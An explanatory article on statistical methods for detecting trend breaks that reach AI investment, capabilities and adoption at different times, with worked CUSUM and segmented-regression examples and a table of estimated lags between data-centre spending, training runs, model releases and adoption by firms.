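# Detecting trend breaks that reach AI investment, capabilities and adoption at different times

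## What staggered breaks are and why they are hard to monitor

A break is a lasting change in the level or growth rate of a series, such as inflation or the readings from a machine. Anyone who asks whether artificial intelligence has sped up is looking for a break, but no single series covers AI. A real change in pace can take months or years to pass from spending on data centres to model training, then to benchmark scores, and then to what people and firms use. Breaks that share an origin but reach different series at different dates are called staggered breaks.

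A data centre in Abilene, Texas, shows the sequence at a single site. Land clearing began around the end of May 2024, according to *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a running record by the AI research institute Epoch AI. The first building was running by about 26 September 2025, sixteen months later, with computing power equal to about 127,000 Nvidia H100 chips. By November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that all eight buildings were in operation, at about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents and a capital cost of $31.2 billion. OpenAI wrote in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had trained GPT-5.5 there. According to a Chinese business-news report, 第一财经's *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026), OpenAI then pretrained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips at its Texas Stargate site and claimed new highs for it in software engineering, computer use and scientific research.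 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, a little over eleven months after the first building opened and twenty-seven months after land clearing began.

Adoption is harder to observe from outside. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reported strong cloud growth at both companies in late October 2026. Cloud growth is a rough measure of adoption, since cloud revenue also includes ordinary storage and computing. Two days later, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the quarter's capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion, up 84% from a year earlier. The stages overlap because spending in autumn 2026 pays for clusters that will train later models, while the same quarter's cloud revenue from AI comes from models that earlier spending made possible.

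From here on, a stage is one of three groups of series: inputs (investment and computing power), capabilities (benchmark measures) and adoption (use and revenue). Upstream means earlier in that order and downstream means later. The propagation lag is the time between a break in one stage and the break it causes in the next. Abilene's sixteen months are not a propagation lag, because clearing land and switching on chips both belong to inputs. The opening of a building is not itself a break either, because a site can open on schedule without changing the total's trend.

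The definition of a break covers two things that look quite different in the data. Suppose a series follows the line a + b·t until date τ, and from then on follows

a + b·t + c + g·(t − τ).

Here c is a jump in level and g is a change in growth rate. For a quantity that grows by a steady percentage, the line describes its logarithm. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures the research judgment of AI systems, reports a change in growth rate in December 2025, when the doubling time of its main measure fell from 14.0 months to 3.0. A jump and a change in growth rate can also happen together. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, show a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models.

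A jump appears at full size immediately, so it is easier to detect early than a change in growth rate, whose effect builds up from zero. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. An index that switched from 6 to 14 points a year would be only 2 points above its old trend after three months. The gap would take seven or eight months to reach 5 points, which is about the width of the 90% interval around the score of o1-mini, an early reasoning model.

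### Why analysts ask several series to agree

A single noisy series is often misleading, and the best-known examples come from recession dating. Equitable Growth's *Is the U.S. economy in a recession* (2022) recounts that US output never fell for two consecutive quarters in the 2001 recession. In 2008, the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), whose committee dates American recessions, declared a recession based on other indicators while official figures still showed output growing. Later revisions turned that growth negative, so output alone would have given the wrong answer at the time.

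AI series have the same weakness. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) searched 2022 for breaks in the joint behaviour of AI innovation and public response, comparing one fit across a 24-month window with separate fits before and after each candidate month. Four of the twelve months held milestones such as the launch of ChatGPT, and the other eight served as placebos. February, a placebo month, ranked first, and the month of ChatGPT's launch ranked eleventh. That low rank may be partly because the score splits both series at the same month, so a public response that lagged by half a year would have weakened it. An index can also move because its makers change the method. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists the ECI's switch to a Bayesian model on 4 November 2026, and splicing old scores to new ones risks creating a break on that date.

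So analysts check whether a second series shows a similar change. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that its capability measure sped up 1.95-fold in April 2024, just under the twofold threshold the paper had set for calling an acceleration. The paper then compared this measure with the time horizon from METR, an evaluation organisation. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. That series may have sped up about 1.75-fold in the same year, which makes the April 2024 acceleration considerably more believable.

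This reasoning doesn't require the two series to turn in the same month. The NBER's criteria are depth, diffusion and duration, and its *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* allows extreme evidence on one to offset weaker evidence on another. Diffusion means that the decline has spread across the economy, which may have taken time.

Analysts tend to require a shared break date without saying so, partly for a statistical reason. If several series break together, pooling them dates the break more precisely than any one series allows, so much econometric work assumes a common break. Oka and Perron (2016) knew of no earlier test of that assumption when they proposed one in *Testing for Common Breaks in a Multiple Equations System*. The rest is probably habit, since breaks in the same quarter look like corroboration while breaks a year apart look unrelated. A simultaneity rule is any monitoring rule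 that raises an alarm only if the series break at one date or within a short window. If change travels from stage to stage, such a rule screens out the pattern that a real change would leave.

Estimated break dates can differ by months even within one stage. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024 in the ECI and October 2024 in METR's time horizon, and describes the two results as consistent. They would count as a disagreement if the dates had to fall within three months of each other.

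### Did it break, when, and why

Three questions get mixed up in arguments about staggered breaks, and each needs its own evidence.

Each series has to be tested for a break against its own past. The result depends heavily on the test's power, which is the probability that it detects a real difference. Three of the four capability measures in Epoch AI's April 2026 report showed acceleration. The fourth, built from a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, did not, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break and the result is weak evidence of steady progress.

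Every estimated break date has a margin of error, so two estimates six months apart may belong to the same event. The test that Oka and Perron propose takes common break dates as its null hypothesis and checks whether the data reject it. When the series are short and noisy, the test will often fail to reject that hypothesis, so the dates may coincide or may differ by less than the test can detect.

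It is even harder to tell whether one break caused the next, because several explanations can fit even when the breaks come in the expected order. OpenAI describes a "flywheel" in which more computing power produces better models, better models bring more use and revenue, and the revenue pays for more computing power. If so, adoption also drives inputs. Companies may also build because they expect demand, so spending can change before use does even though expected use is the reason for it. A new training method can also cause a break in capabilities without a break in spending. Reasoning models may be partly an example of this, but they arrived alongside greater use of computing power when answering, which makes the causes hard to separate.

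### The running sum

All of this applies to data the analyst already has. In monitoring, the analyst has to decide, as each observation arrives, whether a break has occurred, and the standard tool for that is the CUSUM (cumulative sum).

Rescaling gives the series a normal mean of 0 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. A break shifts the mean to d. For a trending series, the observations can be growth per period. A change in growth rate then becomes a lasting shift in the mean, while a jump in level appears as one large value followed by ordinary ones.

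For each observation x, take the log-likelihood ratio: the logarithm of how much more probable x is after a break than before it. With normal noise that is

−(x − d)²/2 + x²/2 = d·x − d²/2.

Before the break x averages 0, so the contribution averages −d²/2. After it x averages d, and the contribution averages d² − d²/2 = +d²/2. The CUSUM adds the contributions up and returns to zero whenever the total turns negative:

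S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + d·x(t) − d²/2), with S(0) = 0.

The alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold. The reset keeps S from falling too low during a long quiet stretch, which would delay the alarm after a real break.

Take d = 1, so that each observation contributes x − 0.5, and a threshold of 2.85. The mean shifts in period 3.

| Period | Observation x | Contribution x − 0.5 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
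| 1 | 1.2 | +0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 (reset from −0.4) |
| 3 | 0.9 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.6 | +1.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 2.1 | +1.6 | 3.0 (alarm) |

The high value in period 1 is noise, and one low value returns the sum to zero. The low value in period 5 doesn't, because the sum has grown large enough by then. The alarm comes in period 6, so the detection delay (the time from a break to the alarm it causes) is three periods. The period after the sum's last zero gives a rough date for the break. Here that is period 3, which happens to be correct.

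The average delay is roughly the threshold divided by the drift, which here is 2.85/0.5, or 5.7 periods. Detection was quicker in the example because the observations after the break averaged above their expected value. At a fixed threshold, halving d cuts the drift to a quarter and makes the delay four times as long.

A lower threshold would shorten the delay, at the price of more false alarms. The false-alarm rate is how often a monitor raises an alarm when nothing has changed, and it equals one divided by the average run length, the mean time to an alarm in an unchanged series. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, tabulates the thresholds. For d = 1 they give:

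| Average run length (periods) | Threshold | Threshold ÷ drift (periods) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.23 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 2.85 | 5.7 |
| 200 | 3.50 | 7.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.07 | 10.1 |

With monthly data, a run length of 100 means one false alarm in a little over eight years. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds between four and five months of delay, which is a fairly good trade. Small breaks take longer to detect. For d = 0.5, with the threshold reset to keep the run length at 100, the same division gives a delay of about 18 months. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows the trade-off for a shift of 0.1 that begins at observation 500. A threshold of 2 detects the shift 60 observations after it begins, but a threshold of 1 sets off a false alarm at observation 112.

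The running sum has more statistical power than a separate test of each new figure. In an example from Bourazas, the mean of a process rises by 0.2 after ten samples of five readings each. A conventional chart, which signals only when one sample mean lies more than three standard errors from normal, has about a half per cent chance of detecting the rise in any given sample, and it never does in this example. The CUSUM signals on the third sample after the change.

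These figures assume that each observation's noise is independent of the last, which is rarely true of economic series. Bourazas shows that a chart designed for an average run length of 200 has an actual average of 38 if half of each period's deviation carries over into the next. The usual remedy is to model the carry-over first and then monitor the residuals.

Much of the older work on sensor networks assumes that a change reaches every sensor at once, but Xie and colleagues point out that in practice it may reach them with delays. Suppose each stage has its own CUSUM, and inputs break a year before capabilities and two years before adoption. During the first year, the inputs sum climbs while the other two stay near zero because their series have not changed yet, so their flatness is not evidence against a break in inputs. A test for one common break date, however, would add the three contributions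 together in each period. With d = 1 in every stage, the total during that year would drift by 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.5 per period, the same rate as the inputs series alone if it had never broken.

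## Set out the stages and the expected lags before looking for breaks

The one-year and two-year gaps in that example were arbitrary. A working monitor needs gaps based on evidence. The analyst should write down those gaps, and what would count as the wrong order, before looking at any break dates, because almost any sequence is easy to explain afterwards. Someone could credit a new training method if capabilities moved first, or argue that demand attracted the investment if revenue did, and both of these do happen.

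The assumed order is inputs, then capabilities, then adoption, connected by four links: capital spending produces a working data centre, the chips there complete a training run, the developer releases the model, and firms start to use it. Each link needs a starting event, a finishing event, and a shortest, likely and longest time between them. The choice of starting event greatly affects the measured lag, since a company may announce a site, apply for power, break ground and pay for chips on dates years apart.

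### From capital spending to a working data centre

The delay depends heavily on scale. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates almost no delay for a developer that rents a few thousand chips and about six months for one that buys tens of thousands. A new data centre takes one to two years, a very large one or a power plant takes two to three, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in computing power adds roughly a year, so a lag measured on 2023 clusters would be too short for 2026 clusters.

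Satellite images and permits give a more direct measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) shows that the large American sites it covers take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power. xAI finished Colossus, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days, the shortest time on record for a big cluster. Lovely's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (2026) gives 18 to 24 months for the building shell in most American markets but, citing the property firm JLL, an average wait of four years for power. Some of that wait probably passes before the capital spending series moves, because a developer can apply for a grid connection long before buying the hardware.

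Hardware makes up most of the spending. Microsoft (2026) put about two thirds of its April to June investment into short-lived assets, mainly processors, which have shorter lead times than land and buildings. Amazon typically pays for land, power, buildings and chips 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers, depending on the component. A surge in chip purchases should therefore become working capacity in closer to 6 months, and a surge in construction in closer to 24. For total spending, 15 months is a reasonable central value because it is the midpoint of Amazon's range and close to the 16 months that Abilene took to open its first building. The minimum is 4 months, from Colossus, and the maximum is 43 months, from the slowest gigawatt site.

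These dates are approximate. Epoch AI normally assumes that a site first operated 150 days after its roof was completed, or later if cooling or power equipment was still missing. Actual fit-out times vary, and xAI's entire Colossus project took less than 150 days.

The lag also changes over time. Over the year to June 2026, Microsoft cut the time between a processor's arrival and its first use by nearly half in its largest regions, and in April Microsoft (2026) reported that its Fairwater site in Wisconsin had opened six weeks early. Six months later, Fitzgerald reports, the company lowered its planned spending for the year by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late. That cut looks like weaker investment in the spending series, but a longer lag caused it.

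### From delivered chips to a finished training run

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts delivered chips that are ready to install, whether or not they are running yet. For example, according to the *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, Epoch AI judged in January 2026 that Amazon had very likely obtained a million of its Trainium2 chips for a site at New Carlisle, Indiana, but could not confirm that all of them were operating. Nvidia records sales even earlier, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows for a gap between a recorded sale and the day OpenAI can use the chips.

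An analyst who uses deliveries as the inputs series should therefore add installation time to training time. Epoch AI allows 150 days for fitting out a building, which is a cautious upper figure for installation time. The table at the end of this section includes installation in the data-centre link and starts the training link once the chips are working, so the total doesn't count the same months twice.

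OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data that Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites. Epoch AI estimates that frontier runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. But their useful length is limited, because a developer that keeps training one model gives up the chance to start later with better chips and algorithms. Past about 8.6 months (interval 6.1 to 14.2), starting later gives the better model.

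On the current trend, runs reach that limit around May 2027. If run length multiplies by 1.4 each year until then, a frontier run in autumn 2026 would last about seven months. An Epoch AI researcher, commenting on *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, treats the limit as an upper bound and says developers also weigh other factors when choosing a run's length. A sensible range is 3 to 14 months, with 7 as the likely value.

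### From a finished run to release, and from release to use

Weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the public announcement, as Epoch AI points out in its data on the working lives of AI chips. GPT-4 took about seven months, from August 2022 to March 2023. GPT-5.5 may have taken only one. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives its release date as 23 April 2026, but the date training ended is less certain. A commenter on *GPT5.5 released* reasons from the possibility that pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large body of text, had only just ended on 24 March. The minimum of one month therefore rests on a guess, and the seven months for GPT-4 is a documented slow case. Three months is a judgement between them. There is no physical maximum, because a company can hold a model back for as long as it likes.

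Evidence on the lag between a model's release and its use by firms is much thinner. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 available through its programming interface a day after release, so a firm whose software already used OpenAI's models could switch almost immediately, which makes the minimum lag effectively zero. Other firms have to buy a product, test it and persuade staff to use it. Microsoft claimed in July 2026 that the time customers took to get from deploying Copilot, its office assistant, to "high usage" had fallen from months to days within a year. High usage means that more than 80% of a customer's users are active each month. Microsoft sells the product, and its measure starts at deployment, so it leaves out the purchase and any trial. NHS England, for example, ran a trial before it began to give Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and staff.

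Copilot also shows how long the step can last. Microsoft made it generally available to large firms in November 2023 and reported its fastest growth in paid seats since launch for the first quarter of 2026, more than two years later. The product had changed a great deal by then, so this lag doesn't measure the response to one model, but it supports an outer limit of about 28 months. Six months is a plausible middle value, though it has the weakest support of the four figures.

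The lag also depends on the choice of adoption series. Microsoft's contracted but not yet recorded revenue has an average duration of 2.3 years, and the company expects to record about 30% of it within twelve months. A break in signed contracts could therefore appear long before the matching break in revenue.

### When a change happened and when it became public

Publication adds a further delay, which differs between series. Each observation needs a reference date, which is the period it describes, and a release date, when outsiders could first see it.

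Company accounts cover a whole quarter. Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft all published their figures for January to March 2026 on 29 April, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. A rise in spending that began on 1 January would have taken almost four months to appear in those accounts.

Capability scores usually appear only after a model's release, because outside evaluators need access to it. Anthropic decided on 24 February 2026 to use Claude Mythos Preview internally but announced it publicly on 7 April, sixteen days before GPT-5.5 (Natural 20, 2026). A benchmark series that uses announcement dates therefore places that capability at least six weeks late. Surveys of firms also lag, since they cover a past period and the results take time to collect and check.

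Amazon's figures for the first quarter of 2026 show how release dates can reverse the apparent order of breaks. Chief executive Andy Jassy put the quarter's AI revenue at Amazon's cloud division at an annual rate of over $15 billion in a letter to shareholders, which SiliconANGLE (2026) covered on 9 April. Amazon's capital spending for the same quarter became public on 29 April. Suppose that spending had broken upwards in January and AI revenue in March. An observer who went by release dates would have seen the revenue break twenty days before the spending break and concluded that adoption led inputs, even though revenue broke two months after spending. The actual lag between spending and the revenue it produced was probably much longer than two months, because Amazon's own range of 6 to 24 months places the spending behind that revenue between early 2024 and autumn 2025.

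Analysts should use reference dates to establish the order of breaks, and release dates to work out what someone monitoring the data could have known at the time. They also need to record changes of definition. In July 2026, for example, Microsoft lengthened the accounting life of its data centres from 15 to 25 years, which means that more of its future leases will not count as capital spending. Because of this change, the company revised its expected capital spending for 2026 to about $175 billion, although its investment plans had not changed.

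### Arrows in both directions

The order from inputs to adoption is an assumption, and several influences run against it or skip a stage:

- inputs → capabilities → adoption: the assumed order
- inputs → adoption: new capacity serves customers who were already waiting
- adoption → inputs: revenue and signed contracts pay for more chips
- capabilities → inputs: investors spend on what they expect models to do
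- capabilities → capabilities: AI speeds up the research behind the next model

New training methods can speed up capabilities without an earlier break in inputs, as reasoning models may partly have done. Epoch AI notes that the 2024 acceleration also roughly coincided with more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from attempts that receive a score. Transformer reports that developers had too few chips for much larger pretraining runs at about the time researchers found more efficient ways to turn computing power into performance. If so, capabilities sped up while chips were short, and anyone watching for a break in compute first would not have seen one.

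It helps to track training compute separately from total compute, because the total can also hide a change in how a developer divides it. Epoch AI estimated that even if investment slowed, companies could keep raising the compute of training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. A single outsized run can have a similar effect. Todd observes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos costs about five times more than earlier models, which suggests that it is about five times larger. Its apparent jump may therefore come from an increase in training compute that Anthropic can't keep repeating.

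A successful product can reverse the first link. Amazon has customer commitments for a substantial part of the cloud spending it planned for 2026, including over $100 billion from OpenAI, and expects much of that spending to earn revenue only in 2027 and 2028. Signed contracts come before the capital spending and recorded revenue comes after it, so whether adoption appears to lead or follow investment depends on whether the analyst measures it by contracts or revenue. Investors also respond to results. Epoch AI expects them to increase investment in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to check the returns before each new step. This response is slow because investors must wait for a full cycle of building, training and selling, and it gets slower as lead times lengthen.

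When capacity is short, inputs can affect adoption directly. Jassy told investors in July 2026 that Amazon would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026 and probably not in 2027 either, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft was also short of capacity and sold what it added within the quarter it became available. During such shortages, cloud revenue can grow faster when a data center opens, even if the models and the number of interested customers stay the same. A break in the revenue trend may therefore reflect construction schedules more than demand.

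When companies spend in anticipation of better capabilities, the stages keep their usual order, but an analyst can infer less from it. In April 2026 Meta raised its spending plan for the year to between $125 billion and $145 billion in pursuit of what Mark Zuckerberg calls "personal superintelligence". City AM's *Big Tech results* points out that Meta has no cloud business to earn revenue from that investment, and Zuckerberg admitted that he had no "very precise plan" for each AI product. Such a break shows that a company expects better models or more use, but neither is certain. Rising component prices also accounted for part of Meta's increase. Because spending in dollars can break when the number of chips doesn't, there is good reason to track both.

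The feedback from AI to AI research is the hardest to measure. Todd reports that Anthropic's staff estimated Mythos made them about four times as productive, while Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated 1.6 times. Progress also depends on computing power and other inputs, so Todd estimates that a 1.6-fold productivity gain would raise the overall pace of progress only about 1.2 times. Even with a fourfold gain, Anthropic expected the pace to less than double. On these spring 2026 estimates, the feedback was too weak to explain the jump from Mythos alone. Stronger feedback would let the capabilities trend break repeatedly without a new break in inputs, and would shorten the lags.

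### The completed lag table

All times are in months. The minima and maxima come from the cases above, and the likely values are judgements for frontier systems in 2026.

| Link | Minimum | Likely | Maximum | What would reverse or bypass the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending to working data centre | 4 | 15 | 43 | Contracts or revenue come first and pay for the spending; a developer rents existing capacity |
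| Working chips to finished training run | 3 | 7 | 14 | A new method raises capability on chips already in use |
| Finished run to public release | 1 | 3 | 7 | The developer uses the model internally and speeds up its next one before release |
| Release to use by firms | 0 | 6 | 28 | New capacity serves waiting customers; a product built on an older model succeeds |
| **End to end** | **8** | **31** | **92** | |

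If the trend in capital spending broke in January 2024, the lags in the table would put the matching break in firms' use of AI anywhere between September 2024 and September 2031. Almost any break in adoption would fall within those seven years, so finding one there is very weak evidence that the two breaks are connected.

Adding the maxima overstates the spread, because all four links are unlikely to run at their slowest together. The ranges are 39, 11, 6 and 28 months wide. If the delays are independent and each range is about equally extreme, the combined width is closer to the square root of the sum of their squares:

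√(39² + 11² + 6² + 28²) ≈ 50 months.

That is still over four years. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because a shortage of chips or power could slow several links at once.

Neighbouring links give a much sharper test. The table gives a range of 4 to 21 months from working chips to public release, with 10 most likely. At Abilene, GPT-5.5 came out seven months after the first building opened, and GPT-6 Astra came out about eleven months after. Both fall inside the range, although one of the minimums used to build it came from GPT-5.5. A model that came out two months after its cluster opened would fall outside the range, and the analyst would have to ask whether most of the training had happened on an earlier cluster.

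## Date the break in each series and test whether the dates differ

The lag of 4 to 21 months from working chips to public release helps only an analyst who can date breaks to within a few months. AI data rarely allow that, so each break date needs a margin of error before analysts compare dates.

### Fit the trend with and without a break

A segmented trend is a line whose slope changes at one or more dates, and segmented regression estimates those dates along with the slopes. In the joined form the two pieces meet at the break, so the jump c from the earlier formula drops out:

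y(t) = a + b·t + g·max(0, t − τ) + noise.

If the analyst knew the break date τ, ordinary least squares would give the other three numbers. Since τ is unknown, the analyst fits the line at each of many candidate dates and keeps the date with the smallest sum of squared errors.

Epoch AI dated the break in the ECI using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Its data points were the 17 frontier models that set a new high score on release. Of 5,000 candidate dates, 8 April 2024 fit the data best. The index grew by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, which is the basis for the claim that progress sped up by 90%.

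A line with a break always fits at least as well as a line without one, because setting g to zero gives back the straight line. An information criterion makes the comparison fairer by charging for each extra parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln(n),

where n is the number of observations, RSS is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of parameters. The model with the lower BIC wins. The straight line has two parameters and the segmented trend has four, since the date counts as one too. The scores that Epoch AI published imply that adding the break reduced the RSS from about 237 to 138. That lowers the first term by 9.1 and raises the penalty by 5.7, so the BIC falls from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch AI converts the difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, which means that the data are 5.7 times as probable under the broken trend as under the straight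 one.

This is moderate evidence, and probably a little weaker than it looks. Searching thousands of dates finds more accidental patterns than adjusting one ordinary parameter, but the BIC penalty is the same for both. With 17 observations, the penalty is 2.8 per parameter, so counting the date as three parameters instead of one would reverse the result. A better check is to simulate many straight-line series with the same amount of noise, run the whole search on each, and count how often it finds an improvement this large.

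Epoch AI instead resampled the frontier points 2,000 times, and the segmented trend had the lower BIC in about 80% of the samples. So the result doesn't depend on one or two models, but this check can't measure how often a similar break would appear by chance if the trend were straight.

### Put an interval around the date

The search also produces the RSS at every candidate date. The data determine the break date well if the RSS rises steeply on both sides of its minimum, but if it stays flat for a year, dozens of dates fit almost equally well. An analyst can build a confidence interval by keeping every date whose likelihood is close enough to the best one, or by using a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws models at random with replacement, rebuilds the frontier and refits the trend.

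Epoch AI used the bootstrap to calculate a 90% interval for the date of the ECI's break, which runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, a span of 17 months. The interval for the speed-up is also wide, from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

Part of the reason is that no model in the data reached a new high between GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. The frontier therefore contains very little information about when the slope might have changed during those eleven months. The early end of the interval falls three days after GPT-4's release.

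Simple geometry gives a useful cross-check. A joined break is the point where two lines cross, so the error in its date is the uncertainty about the vertical gap between the lines at that point, divided by the difference in their slopes:

standard error of τ ≈ (standard error of the gap) / g.

The ECI's frontier models scatter by about 3.3 points around the segmented trend. Given the spacing of their release dates, this scatter makes the gap uncertain by about 3.5 points. Dividing that by g, the slope difference of 7.1 points a year, gives a standard error of 0.49 years, or 5.9 months, for the break date. The resulting 90% interval would be 19 months wide, close to the bootstrap's 17. Modest accelerations are so hard to date because halving g doubles the error.

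### Is the six-month gap a lag?

Epoch AI dates the 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024 but gives no interval for that date. October falls after the ECI's interval, which ends on 19 August, but this doesn't show that the time horizon broke later, because the October date is also uncertain.

The same geometry gives a rough interval for the October 2024 break, using the time horizons that Epoch AI lists. Seven models set a new record up to October 2024, and eight did afterwards. The logarithm of the time horizon grew by 1.27 a year in the first group and 1.77 in the second, which is 40% faster and matches the published figure. The gap between the two fitted lines has a standard error of about 0.24. Dividing that by the slope difference of 0.51 gives a standard error for the break date of 0.47 years, or about 5.6 months.

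For the difference between the two dates, the errors combine:

√(5.9² + 5.6²) ≈ 8.1 months.

The observed six-month gap is about three quarters of a standard error. If both measures had broken on the same day, a gap at least this large would appear nearly half the time, so noise alone could explain it. But the data don't rule out a lag either, because the 90% interval for the difference runs from the time horizon breaking about 7 months before the ECI to it breaking about 19 months after.

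This calculation treats the two errors as independent, although many of the same models appear in both series. A correlation of 0.5 between the errors would reduce the standard error of the difference to 5.8 months, and the gap would still be only about one standard error. A six-month gap would be significant at the 5% level only if the standard error fell to about three months.

### Other trend models give other dates

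The choice of trend model can move the break date by as much as the noise does. In a later analysis with data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI sorted the frontier models into reasoning and non-reasoning groups and fitted a separate line to each, instead of searching for a break date. The faster trend therefore starts on 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out.

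On that day, the reasoning trend stands at 137.3 points, 4.7 above the non-reasoning trend at about 132.6. A joined trend can't contain a jump, so the easiest way to fit the higher scores is to start the steeper slope earlier. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in February 2024, about seven months before September. If the ECI really jumped in September 2024 and also began to grow faster, a joined fit would therefore tend to put the break between February and September, a range that includes April. So the April and September dates may well describe the same event, and may differ because of the shape of the fitted line.

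The split by model type can't be used to test its own date. Epoch AI counts every model up to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as non-reasoning, apart from seven named exceptions, and every later model as reasoning. This leaves no comparison group after February 2025, so the reasoning trend also includes the effects of anything else that changed from then on.

In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI compared eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the METR time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML V2. The curves were a straight line, the split by model type, a piecewise line with its breaks chosen by BIC, and five smooth curves that bend upwards, ranging from a gentle logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI tested each curve on data not used to fit it, rather than relying on a penalty for extra parameters. It fitted the curve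 to the early models, predicted the scores of models released over the next six months, then added one observation and repeated the process.

The split by model type predicted best on three of the four measures, but several of the upward-bending curves also did well. A smooth acceleration has no break date, but segmented regression will still estimate one. If a series follows a steady upward curve such as t² and is sampled evenly, the best-fitting break is the middle of the sample. Two such series that cover different periods would therefore appear to break at different times because their records have different midpoints. The middle of the ECI sample is December 2023, well inside the 17-month interval. Epoch AI acknowledged that it had not compared its April 2024 break with smooth exponential growth.

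On the WeirdML index, a single straight line predicted best. The short record before reasoning models may hide a break, but Epoch AI also suggests that developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on settings like WeirdML's, where a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Either way, WeirdML has no break date to compare with the others, so an analyst should leave it out of any calculation of lags instead of treating it as a series that hasn't broken yet.

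### Estimate one date from several series

When there is good reason to think that several series broke at the same time, analysts can use all of them together to date the break. Bai, Lumsdaine and Stock (1998) developed the standard method in *Testing for and Dating Common Breaks in Multivariate Time Series*. It fits a model to all the series for each candidate date, with a separate change in each series at that date, and selects the date with the highest joint likelihood. The joint likelihood accounts for correlation between the noise in different series.

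The gain is easiest to see for a shift in the mean of d standard deviations. Putting the break one period too early or too late costs an average of d²/2 in log-likelihood, the same quantity that drives the CUSUM. If three independent series share the date, the same error costs three times as much, so wrong dates stand out three times as clearly. The usual large-sample 95% interval for the date is about

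± 11/(m·d²) periods,

where m is the number of series. With d = 1, a single series gives ±11 periods, two give ±5.5 and three give ±3.7.

The length of the record doesn't appear in this formula. Observations from long before the break help to establish the old level, but only those near the break help to date it. Bai, Lumsdaine and Stock showed that the interval for a break of this kind doesn't shrink as the sample gets longer, but does shrink as more series share the break. They applied the method to output growth in three European countries, and to consumption, investment and output in the United States.

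Correlated noise reduces the gain from combining series. If three series have equal shifts and the noise in each pair has a correlation of 0.5, together they provide only as much information as 1.5 independent series.

A rough pooling of the two capability measures gives a shared break date of mid-July 2024. If the measures' errors are independent, the standard error of the shared date is about four months, compared with nearly six for each measure alone. The first reasoning models appeared within two months of the shared date, so the two agree reasonably well.

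This precision depends on the series sharing a break date. If one series broke a year after the other, the estimator still returns a single date, often with a narrow interval, and that date can be wrong for both. Forcing one date on staggered breaks also weakens the evidence that any break happened.

### Test the assumption of a shared date

Oka and Perron designed their test for exactly this assumption. It compares how well the data fit with one date and with several:

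1. Choose a model for each series and decide how many breaks it has. In the simplest case each series has one shift in its mean, and part of each period's deviation carries over into the next.
2. Fit all the series together with separate break dates, searching every combination of dates, and record the highest log-likelihood.
3. Fit them again with one date for all the series and record the highest log-likelihood under that restriction.
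4. Subtract the second figure from the first and double the result. This is the test statistic. It can't be negative, because separate dates are always free to coincide.
5. Reject the shared date if the statistic is higher than a critical value that chance alone would exceed only 5% of the time.

Finding the critical value takes the most work. For most likelihood-ratio tests an analyst can look it up in a table, but here it depends on the sizes of the shifts and the correlations in the noise, so the analyst simulates it for each application. The computer generates a few thousand random paths that match the estimated shifts and noise, fits each one with and without the shared date, and records the difference in fit. The critical value is the 95th percentile of those differences.

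The search also requires a minimum share of the sample on each side of a break, often 15%. A monthly record from January 2022 to October 2026 has 58 observations, so the test could not date a break in roughly the last nine months, the period that matters most to someone monitoring AI.

In *Testing for Common Breaks in a Multiple Equations System*, Oka and Perron test whether American inflation in durable goods, nondurable goods and services shifted at the same date, as Clark (2006) had assumed. Using quarterly data from 1984 to 2002, they obtained a statistic of 9.0 for the three series, well above the critical value of 5.2, so they rejected a shared date. When they tested the series in pairs, they found that nondurables and services could share a date, with a statistic of 0.7 against a critical value of 2.5, but durables matched neither.

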